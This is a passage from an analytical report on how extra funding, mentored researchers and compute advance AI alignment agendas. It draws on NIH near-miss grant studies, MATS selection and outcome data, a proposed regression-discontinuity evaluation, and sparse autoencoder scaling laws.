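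Goodfire comes closer to a test of one agenda because it works only on interpretability. According to Longterm Wiki, it raised $50 million in April 2025, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. McAleese's 2025 list gives it 29 FTEs, almost a quarter of the interpretability total. However, the valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, and a company can become valuable by selling tools without speeding up the underlying science. The rest of the agenda was also changing, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a shift away from SAEs in March 2025.

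In both cases, no one appears to have published measurements of the agenda's progress from before and after the money arrived. The Alignment Project could still produce good evidence, because it ranked its applicants and rejected many of them. It could estimate what its grants achieved if it tracked the applicants just below the funding cutoff as carefully as those just above it.

### What grants bought at the US National Institutes of Health

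Economists have made this kind of near-miss comparison at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Reviewers score each application, and the NIH funds most of those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be almost equally good, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this method on applications from 1980 to 2000. A standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over the next five years, a 7 per cent increase. One likely reason for the small effect is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere and did the research anyway. The estimate therefore measures the effect of winning this grant, which can be much smaller than the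 effect of having any funding.

A second study, *Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019), followed about 1,200 junior scientists whose NIH applications had narrowly succeeded or failed. Those who narrowly missed were more likely to drop out of the NIH system. But 16.1 per cent of the papers the near-miss group published in the next five years were among the most cited 5 per cent in their field, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winners. The departure of weaker applicants explained only part of this difference. Judging the grants by the average quality of papers would therefore suggest that the money did harm.

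The returns to funding look better when researchers measure a whole area of science. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay et al., 2019) used quirks in the NIH's funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others with equally promising applications. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies. This method captures benefits to people who never received a grant, which a comparison of individual applicants misses, but it needs many research areas, and alignment has only a few dozen agendas.

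The reasoning in these studies applies to alignment better than their numbers do. An interpretability researcher who misses a grant may have fewer alternatives than a medical researcher, so the grant may matter more. A researcher who could get a job at an AI company may have better alternatives, though the job might be in a different agenda. For a funder who cares about a single agenda, that move is a loss even if the researcher publishes more.

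Sample size is a harder problem. If the standard deviation of papers per researcher is about equal to the mean, a study would need around 3,200 people on each side of the cut-off to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7 per cent effect. That is far more than work on any alignment agenda. With 30 on each side, the study could reliably detect only an increase of about 70 per cent or more. A funder could pool several rounds to get more people, but the agenda's methods and the AI tools its researchers use would change over those years.

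## What mentorship programmes reveal about added researchers

Mentorship programmes come closer than research grants to showing what one more researcher adds, because they place newcomers on an agenda that already has a leader and a list of problems. The most detailed evidence comes from MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a fellowship that matches about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each round. Fellows do research under their mentor for about ten weeks, and many continue for several more months in an extension phase.

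### How a mentor gets another fellow

For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80 places. A panel of 12 advisers rated the applicants and suggested how many fellows each should have. Mentors then chose their own fellows.

A year earlier, MATS had explicitly tried to assign each place to the mentor with whom one more fellow would add most. It might give an experienced mentor four fellows before giving a newer mentor one, but it recognised that a new mentor's first fellow could add more than an experienced mentor's eighth. MATS made these judgements about marginal returns without measurements of what earlier fellows had added.

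In a survey that winter, 95 per cent of mentors said the time for an extra fellow would come out of their own projects, and 20 per cent said it would come out of time for their other fellows. After the programme, far fewer mentors than expected reported that it had advanced their agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors hoping for more than could be done in ten weeks. But one mentor said an interpretability benchmarking project was getting done that otherwise would not have been, and another had hired a fellow from an earlier round to work on their agenda.

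MATS also pays for fellows' computing and provides research managers, who check on projects every week. The median fellow and the median mentor each thought these managers had helped them accomplish 10 per cent more. A mentor who hired another junior researcher without this support might therefore gain less.

### The 2026 selection data

MATS (2026), an unusually detailed analysis of the programme's selection process, appeared online in May 2026. It draws on anonymised applications, mentor ratings and publication records, and recommends how to choose the autumn 2026 fellows. The website names no author, and a few technical notes refer to "project memory", which suggests that an AI agent did some of the work. The analysis is best treated as an internal working document. It contains data that outsiders do not have, but nobody outside MATS appears to have checked it, and its text sometimes contradicts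 its tables.

In the summer 2026 round, 2,203 people applied, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Of these, 804 reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the previous four rounds. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the share of fellows rated 8 or higher stayed between 25 and 35 per cent. These stable ratings may not show that MATS can keep adding researchers without any fall in what each one contributes.

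But the number of fellows hardly grew over those rounds (95, 76, 106 and 93 were rated), so the ratings could not show what happens when a programme expands. The larger 2026 round had only just begun, so the analysis has no ratings for it.

The ratings are also a doubtful measure of output. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the four scores. Mentors seem to form one general impression of a fellow and base all four scores on it. They may also judge fellows against others in the same round, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if every fellow became twice as productive. None of the four scores reflects the research a mentor gave up to supervise the fellow.

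Even the steadiness of the scores is a little uncertain. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, two of the rounds came with an overall score, but the analyst had to construct one for the latest round by averaging the four marks. The same page gives averages of about 7.0 to 7.1 for the two earlier rounds, slightly below the range in the overview.

People who know MATS well disagree about whether its participants have improved. In an online discussion, a MATS organiser wrote that mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently increased. A critic who hires for Lightcone, an organisation in the same Berkeley community, thought the median participant had steadily become worse, because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The organiser replied that most mentors now care mainly about research execution.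 Both could be right about the participants they had met, since the organiser was judging technical ability and the critic was judging how well they understood the risk.

### Publications need time

Paper counts don't depend on mentors' opinions, but they introduce a timing problem. The next table combines figures from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which separately lists the fellows who appear to have stayed for the extension phase.

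| Round | Fellows tracked | With at least one publication | Average citations per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 (65%) | 44 |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 (76%) | 35 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 (77%) | 16 |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 2 |

When MATS compiled these figures, fellows from summer 2024 had had about two years to publish, while those from winter 2026 had had only about six months. The drop in the last rows is therefore not evidence of diminishing returns. A fair comparison would count each round's papers and citations over the same period, perhaps the first 18 months after the programme.

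In the first four rounds in the table, 75 per cent of the fellows who apparently stayed for the extension had published, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The extra months of support may have helped, but the gap may also reflect selection. In 2024, MATS described choosing fellows for the extension partly on their mentors' endorsements and the grades of their research plans, so stronger researchers were probably more likely to stay.

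MATS cannot easily check one measure of success against another. Each fellow writes a research plan, which reviewers grade, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with other measures. The grades' correlation with mentor ratings was 0.23 in one round, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the latest. Their correlation with publications never exceeded 0.08. Either the measures capture different kinds of success or they are mostly noise.

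### How well applications predict performance

In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS concludes that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentor ratings, but the figures in its table are 8 per cent for one round, 34 for the next and 26 for the third. The higher figures partly reflect small samples. The model for the middle round seems to have used nine predictors for 67 fellows, and nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14 per cent of the variation in a group that size.

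The problem was clearest with a coding test. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to be admitted, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The test may still be useful, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. If nearly all of them can program well enough, small differences in programming skill may not matter.

Poor prediction could make the programme's effect easier to measure. It suggests that MATS cannot reliably distinguish the applicants it narrowly accepts from those it narrowly rejects, so those narrowly rejected could make a good comparison group.

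### What alumni say would have happened anyway

So far MATS has relied on asking its alumni about the programme's effect. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Seventy-eight per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Another 10 per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months.

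The 78 per cent figure is weaker than it sounds. "Possibly" could mean a small chance, and MATS does not report it separately from "probably". Only 68 per cent of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78 per cent is presumably a share of that group, which would be about 38 of the roughly 157 alumni. If the programme made no such difference to those who did not reply, the share falls to about 24 per cent of all alumni. The most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which usually takes much less work than a conference paper.

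Thirty per cent of alumni also said they would have taken part in MATS without any stipend. This casts doubt on how much difference the programme made, because people that committed might well have found another way into alignment research. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent mentioned alignment research with one.

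A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate and warns that people with successful careers were more likely to answer. Respondents most often credited the programme with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30) and giving them professional connections (24). MATS nevertheless concludes in the accompanying text that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. If that is right, the programme might mainly help people win jobs that someone else would have filled, which would do little for an agenda. The counts can't establish which mattered more, because respondents may be wrong about why they succeeded.

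AI Safety Camp, a cheaper programme that puts newcomers into project teams, paid for an outside assessment. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 past participants instead of relying only on a survey. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but afterwards published something unrelated to their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people who already had research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

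Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. The true range is wider, because combining their highest cost with their lowest success rate gives $60,000, and the opposite combination gives $6,000. They had no comparison group, so some of the eight participants who changed careers might have done so anyway, and they did not measure the quality of anyone's research. Arb Research, which produced the assessment, disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp and had friends in the community.

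### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who proposed collecting hiring records, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to search their websites and checked each figure herself. None had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had specified its measures of success before a round began.

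| Published evidence | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a round ran | 0 |
| The response rate behind survey claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

By her count, funders had put at least $70 million into such programmes. One of them, BlueDot Impact, had raised $35 million and advertised that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months. It did not define such a role or say how many graduates it had counted. Kairos raised $50 million after a retrospective it called shallow identified around 80 people who went into full-time roles. Its mentorship programme, SPAR, expected to accept more than 500 people in one round.

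The audit covered only what programmes had published. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, had investigated the programme in detail but kept the results private. That investigation may contain good evidence, but other funders cannot use it. After reading the audit, ML4Good, a training programme not among the 17, published its own impact assessment and said it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next round.

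### A near-miss study, step by step

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as economists have done with NIH grants. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. Programmes already have most of what it requires, because they score their applicants and keep the scores.

The researchers would first choose an outcome and publish their plan before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests counting the applicants who work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. The researchers would then obtain the old application scores. Applicants gave their data for a different purpose, so a programme would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification. The researchers should work with records that do not identify anyone.

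Next, someone who does not know who was accepted would look up each person's career on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, including the careers of those who left the field. A large replication of the grant studies found that scientists who narrowly missed an early grant seemed to do better later partly because the more successful ones were more likely to reapply. Looking only at people who stayed in alignment could create the same false impression.

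Finally, the researchers would estimate how much the outcome jumps at the cut-off. A simple version of the model is:

outcome = a + τ × accepted + b × (score − cut-off)

"Accepted" is 1 for people above the cut-off and 0 for those below, a is the expected outcome just below the cut-off, and τ is the effect of acceptance. The slope b accounts for better applicants having better careers even without the programme. If the trend among rejected applicants predicts that 50 per cent will have AI safety jobs at the cut-off, and the trend among accepted applicants predicts 65 per cent there, τ is 15 percentage points.

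Some accepted people decline, and some on the waiting list get a place later. If crossing the cut-off raises the chance of taking part by 80 percentage points, the researchers would divide 15 points by 0.8 and estimate the effect of taking part at about 19 points.

The 2026 MATS data show why the choice of cut-off matters. Applicants to the main, empirical track ordinarily reached the final stage on the basis of an automated score. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced this way, so getting just over the cut-off gave them almost no chance of a place, which makes this cut-off less useful to study than it might seem. Others reached the final stage by different routes, according to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* Mentors ranked five of the 14 people who advanced because of an excellent coding test.

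The mentors' own rankings would work better. Researchers could compare the last people to receive offers from each mentor with the first people on that mentor's waiting list. With 126 offers spread over roughly 100 mentors, many mentors would have made only one or two, so the comparison would include some of the strongest fellows as well as marginal ones.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose half of the near-miss applicants end up working in AI safety, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

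n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The number of people needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 385 people in each group.

MATS had 63 people on its 2026 waiting list. Comparing them with the 63 people just above them could reliably detect a rise from 50 per cent only if it reached at least about 74 per cent, but two such rounds would be enough to detect the 20-point effect. A full discontinuity model needs more people because it must also estimate the trend in scores. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off, fitting one straight line for that trend roughly quadruples the required sample, to about 360 people in each group.

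Smaller programmes would have to pool their applicants. ARENA takes about 30 people in a round, and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16. Pooling would give an average effect across programmes that may work quite differently, and would leave very few people on any single agenda.

Many people in the comparison group would also join another programme. Chris Clay compiled profiles of 647 alumni from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. As with the NIH grants, a near-miss study would therefore measure only how much better MATS is than the applicant's next option.

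### The objections from MATS and others

Another reader of the audit suggested going further and randomly assigning places among the best applicants. In responding to the audit, Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their fellows, and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Giving a top mentor a slightly weaker fellow would waste time, which Kidd considers especially valuable because transformative AI may be a few years away. The programme's most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

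These are serious drawbacks for a randomised trial, but they do not apply to Thomas-Walters's design. She replied that a retrospective study would neither require mentors to take fellows they had not chosen nor make any round worse. The delay is not an obstacle either, since enough time has passed to study the rounds of 2024 and early 2025.

Kidd also argued that MATS mainly tries to speed people into AI safety careers, including people who would have got there eventually. A study that measures only where people work after 18 months could miss this benefit. Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the time to each person's first role, which would also test alumni's own estimates of how much MATS had accelerated their work.

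The long tail of impact is harder to measure. Commenting on the summer 2023 round, a MATS staff member found it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the programme's impact. An assessor who has rated hundreds of ML4Good applicants considers the fifteenth-best about as good as the sixteenth, but expects the best three to achieve more than the next 12 combined. A near-miss study compares applicants close to the cutoff, so it would provide little evidence about those three.

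Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so the programme may make a larger difference to marginal applicants. That is plausible if the difference is whether someone enters the field, but less so if it is how much they achieve. An excellent researcher who would have joined anyway might still do far more valuable work after meeting the right mentor.

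Her other reply is stronger. A funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know about the people near the cut-off, because they would fill the extra ten. The design does not provide the average effect, which a funder would need to decide whether the whole programme should exist.

The strongest researchers may not all be among the top-ranked applicants, either. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's reassessment of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If selection is that unreliable, ten extra places could include an exceptional researcher. But a study with 90 people in each group might contain only one or two such researchers, so any estimate of total research value would depend heavily on which group they happened to be in.

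### The second fellow and the tenth

A successful near-miss study would show that a fellowship changes careers, but not that it advances a research agenda. A fellow might get a job in interpretability that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken. Another might solve an important problem for their mentor and then leave the field, which would count as a failure in a career study.

Fellows' career needs can also conflict with research goals during the programme. One mentor in the discussion about MATS said that fellows benefit most from projects they can show to employers, even when mentors want them to spend the time thinking carefully.

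The cost of supervision matters most for the agenda, and a career study omits it. The winter 2023–24 survey has enough data for a rough illustration. Mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each fellow. Judging by their answers about research management, mentors valued their own time at about $690 an hour and fellows valued theirs at about $160. Suppose a fellow works 40 hours a week, and each new fellow also reduces every existing fellow's output by 5 per cent because the mentor has less time for them.

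| Weekly value | Second fellow | Tenth fellow |
|---|---|---|
| The new fellow's own work | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| The mentor's lost time | −$2,070 | −$2,070 |
| Lost output of existing fellows | −$320 | −$2,880 |
| Net addition | $4,010 | $1,450 |

In this example the tenth fellow adds about a third as much as the second, even if both are equally able and get equally good jobs afterwards. The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent loss. Without it, each would add $4,330. Only a fifth of mentors expected an extra fellow to take time from the others, but most of them had fewer fellows than they had asked for. Żurek found that senior mentors are scarce, so a programme that grows by giving each mentor more fellows may eventually make such losses common.

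MATS could start to measure the returns to more researchers by recording, for each mentor and round, how many fellows the mentor asked for, how many they got, and everything the whole team produced, including the mentor's own papers. It should also record how the mentor ranked each fellow. A mentor's tenth choice may contribute less because they are a weaker researcher or because they get less supervision, and these problems have different remedies.

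Advisers recommend more fellows for the mentors they rate highly, so comparing large teams with small ones would mislead. It would be better to compare mentors who asked for the same number of fellows but received different numbers because money ran out. In winter 2023–24, for instance, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it afford about 18 more fellows.

A lottery among mentors would be better still. MATS could identify mentors who want one more fellow, randomly choose which of them get one, and let those mentors pick their own fellow. This would avoid Kidd's main objection, because no mentor would have to accept an unwanted fellow. A blind panel could then rate each team's output.

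Such a lottery could measure a second fellow's contribution much more easily than a tenth's. Suppose fellows' outputs vary independently, with a standard deviation equal to the average output. Detecting an increase equal to one fellow's average output would require about 24 mentors in each group when teams grow from one fellow to two, but about 150 when they grow from nine to ten, because variation among the other nine obscures the tenth's contribution. Determining whether the tenth adds that full amount or only half would require about 600 mentors in each group.

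Very few MATS mentors have as many as ten fellows. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, took ten into the main research phase in winter 2023–24, but in the winter 2024–25 round the median fellow shared a mentor with only two others. MATS could find out within a few rounds whether a second or third fellow is worth adding, but it would need many years of pooled data to answer reliably for a tenth.

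## How sparse autoencoder error falls with compute

Researchers can measure what more compute adds to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) far more easily than what another research fellow adds to a team, because they can train the same design at many sizes, hold everything else fixed and score each run automatically. The resulting curve is probably the clearest measure of returns to compute in any alignment agenda.

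### Training an SAE step by step

An SAE learns from a language model that has already finished its own training, known as the subject model. Researchers run text through the subject model and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives one list of numbers, x, and the SAE processes it as follows:

1. The encoder gives every latent a score for how strongly its pattern appears in x.
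2. A rule sets nearly all the scores to zero. Under the TopK rule, only the k highest survive. These surviving scores are the sparse code, z.
3. Each latent has its own direction, a list as long as x. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's score and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, x̂.
4. The training program measures the squared distance between x and x̂, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

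In symbols:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

W_enc and W_dec are the encoder and decoder weights, and b is an adjustable offset. Older designs keep every positive score and add a penalty for total activity to the loss, which pushes most scores to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes using this approach on one of Anthropic's commercial models.

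Researchers usually divide the squared distance by the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 then means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than that guess. The loss doesn't reward latents that a person can understand, so an SAE with lower error isn't necessarily more useful.

### Where the compute goes

For a given subject model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. Larger subject models increase training compute because they take more compute to run and usually have longer lists of activations, so each latent needs more weights. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights, each list has 3,584 numbers, so an SAE with a million latents needs about 7.5 billion weights to cover a single layer.

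Templeton and colleagues trained many small SAEs to find how best to divide a compute budget between latents and training steps. With the best split, loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute cut the loss by about the same percentage. The best number of latents grew slightly faster with compute than the best number of steps.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that spending the whole budget on one of the two works badly. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives the lowest error they reached in each setting.

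| Latents | Error after 128 million tokens | Error after 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 0.339 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 0.335 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 0.327 | 0.280 |

For the smallest dictionary, training on ten times as many tokens lowered the error by only 0.014. With the shorter training run, using eight times as many latents lowered it by 0.034. Doing both lowered it by 0.080, well over the sum of the separate reductions. With the longer run, successive doublings of the dictionary size lowered the error by 0.028, 0.022 and 0.017, so returns were already falling.

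### The 2024 scaling law

Anthropic researchers had measured how SAE loss falls with compute by April 2024. Two months later, OpenAI's Superalignment team published a formula that covers both the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving, then fitted this law:

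L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

L is the predicted error, n is the number of latents, k is the number active at once, and the logarithms are natural. The first term shrinks as n grows. The second does not depend on n, so adding latents while k stays the same cannot bring L below it.

With 32 active latents, log k is 3.466 and the law simplifies to:

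L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.199

| Latents | Removable error | Floor | Total error | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 1 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 31 times |
| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 | 3,000 times |

Going from 2^17 to 2^24 latents multiplies the dictionary size by 128 and lowers the predicted error from about 0.42 to 0.30. The compute column uses the paper's separate finding that the number of tokens needed to finish training grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary 128 times as large therefore needs about 23 times as many tokens, which makes the total compute about 128 × 23, or 3,000, times as large.

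Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 11 per cent of the removable error, which is the error above the floor. The first doubling in this range lowers total error by 0.023, and the last lowers it by 0.012 even though it adds 64 times as many latents. At 2^24 latents, the floor makes up two-thirds of the remaining error. Halving the removable part again would take about 71 times as many latents, or 1.2 billion, and over 1,000 times as much compute.

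The figure for 2^24 latents is a prediction. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the compute to finish training it and left it out of the fit.

At 2^17 latents, raising k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 64 lowers the predicted error from 0.419 to 0.375, the same as quadrupling the dictionary size. The higher k adds little compute per token, but it doubles the number of active latents to interpret in each sparse code. Comparisons between SAEs are therefore fair only at the same sparsity.

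Similar power laws appear in different kinds of data. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts. Error scaled as the number of latents raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, and as compute raised to a power between −0.11 and −0.16. At those rates, halving the error would take between 76 and 545 times as much compute. The fitted curves don't include a minimum error, so the compute needed could be higher.

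### Larger subject models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues studied increasingly large models from the GPT-4 family, holding k at 32. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Koriagin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Qwen3 family of open models. With 32,000 latents and 1.28 billion training tokens, the lowest error was 0.204 for the model with 1.7 billion weights and 0.257 for the one with 8 billion.

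An interpretability team with a fixed compute budget would therefore explain less of each new generation of models unless its methods improved.

### Latents that pile up on common features

The fitted law describes how quickly returns fall, but not why. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers one possible explanation. It treats training as choosing how many latents to assign to each feature, meaning each concept that the subject model represents.

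In the simplest case, every feature is either on or off, and one latent is enough to capture it. An SAE then does best by learning the most common features first. Each new latent captures a slightly rarer feature and so reduces the average error by less, but the SAE still learns as many features as it has latents.

Other features take a range of values that lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the latents divided it into arcs. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs became shorter and the loss kept falling slightly. Suppose a feature like this appears 10,000 times as often as some rare feature. A latent that reduces the error on the common feature by a thousandth would then reduce total error ten times as much as one that captures the rare feature perfectly.

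Their model has two exponents. The i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so α measures how quickly features become rare. The error on one feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents, so β measures how much extra latents help with a feature the SAE has already found. These symbols have nothing to do with the β of the Jones law. For an SAE with N latents in total, the model predicts:

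| | If α is less than β | If β is less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss is proportional to | N^(−α) | N^(−β) |
| Number of features found is proportional to | N | N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |

When β is less than α, latents accumulate on common features as the SAE grows, and the share that represent new features shrinks towards zero. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would represent only five times as many features and lower the loss by 11 per cent. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature a manifold and left the others as on/off features. With β well below α, an SAE with 100 million latents represented just 3 million features.

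The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth curve is not evidence that larger dictionaries capture new features at a steady rate.

Whether real SAEs have this problem is still unknown. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. The paper speculatively borrows values for α of 0.07 and 0.34 from research on how language models improve with size. Both are above 0.05, which would put SAEs in the bad case. Another estimate of α, 0.5 to 0.7, is based on how often latents fire in real SAEs. It looks mistaken because, by the paper's own definition, the measured slopes of 0.57 to 0.74 should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative.

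The best evidence against a pile-up comes from a more realistic version of the sphere experiment. Earlier work had found that features in real models vary in strength as well as in position on the manifold. When the synthetic features varied in both ways, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, which leaves the rest available for other features. The team also looked for crowded latents in SAEs trained on a Gemma model and found few pairs with nearly the same direction. The possibility of a pile-up is therefore a reason to check what new latents represent, but it is not yet an established cause of falling returns.

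### Why the curve differs between layers

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suggested that some of the activations have little structure for an SAE to use. When they tested random noise, error fell with dictionary size with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations from the small model GPT-2. At those rates, doubling the dictionary would cut the error by about 3 per cent for noise and 16 per cent for GPT-2.

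In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose that the shape of the activations also matters. They analysed 844 SAEs that Google DeepMind released for two Gemma 2 models, covering all 26 layers of the smaller model and all 42 of the larger. For each layer they estimated the exponent describing how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, then compared it with measurements of the layer's activations.

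The two most important of those measurements are intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when bent. Curvature measures how far the activations bend away from a flat surface. An SAE adds up a few straight directions, so it can match a flat sheet well but leaves some error when it approximates a curved one.

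Curvature alone accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in exponents between layers of the smaller model and 93 per cent in the larger. Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 88 and 81 per cent. Both measures change with depth, so the team also tested whether they predict anything that a layer's position does not. They held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their exponents from the other layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83 per cent of the variation in the smaller model and 96 per cent in the larger. The best prediction from depth alone explained 18 per cent in the larger model, and in the smaller model it did worse than guessing the average.

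A low exponent can mean that each new latent does little to reduce the error or that the error is already close to its floor. Telling these cases apart requires results from at least three dictionary sizes. Most layers had only two, so Zaher and colleagues could fit floors at just six layers, three in each model. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors.

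At the three layers of the smaller model, fits without a floor gave exponents that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Fits that included the floor gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.40. A higher floor therefore caused most of the apparent slowdown at these layers. This matters for a budget because a larger dictionary would still remove error above the floor at a good rate, but there would be less of that error left to remove.

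Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together in real models, so the team also built 150 artificial datasets in which the two varied independently. Among the 113 curved datasets with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82 per cent of the variation in how quickly error fell, and curvature explained 9 per cent. Curvature explained 51 per cent of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and intrinsic dimension explained 23 per cent. SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat datasets almost perfectly.

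The experiment is good evidence that curvature can leave an error that larger dictionaries remove only slowly, but weaker evidence about the size of the floor in real models. The largest artificial dictionary had only 4,096 latents, so the error it left is not a true limit. Google DeepMind trained the released SAEs with 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens and those with a million on 16 billion, but by the n^0.65 rule the larger ones needed about 60 billion to be equally well trained. Incomplete training may therefore explain some of the flattening at large sizes.

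### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Every point on one of these curves comes from the same recipe, applied to one layer of one model at one level of sparsity, so the curve measures the return to compute under a fixed method. It cannot be used to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute replaces researchers, because the number of researchers does not vary along it. Because the method is fixed, the curve also cannot be used to estimate λ, which describes how fast research improves its methods.

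Even the return to compute depends on how an analyst defines output. In the worked example, 3,000 times as much compute cuts total error by 29 per cent and removable error by 55 per cent. If output is defined as one divided by the error, its elasticity with respect to compute is about 0.04 for total error and 0.10 for removable error. Doubling compute therefore raises output by 7 per cent when output is based on removable error.

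A better method gives a lower error at every level of compute. Gao and colleagues found that, at least with 128 active latents, error fell faster with dictionary size under the TopK rule than under the older design, so TopK's advantage grew with scale. They also wrote code that skips calculations for inactive latents, which could in theory cut compute by up to a factor of six.

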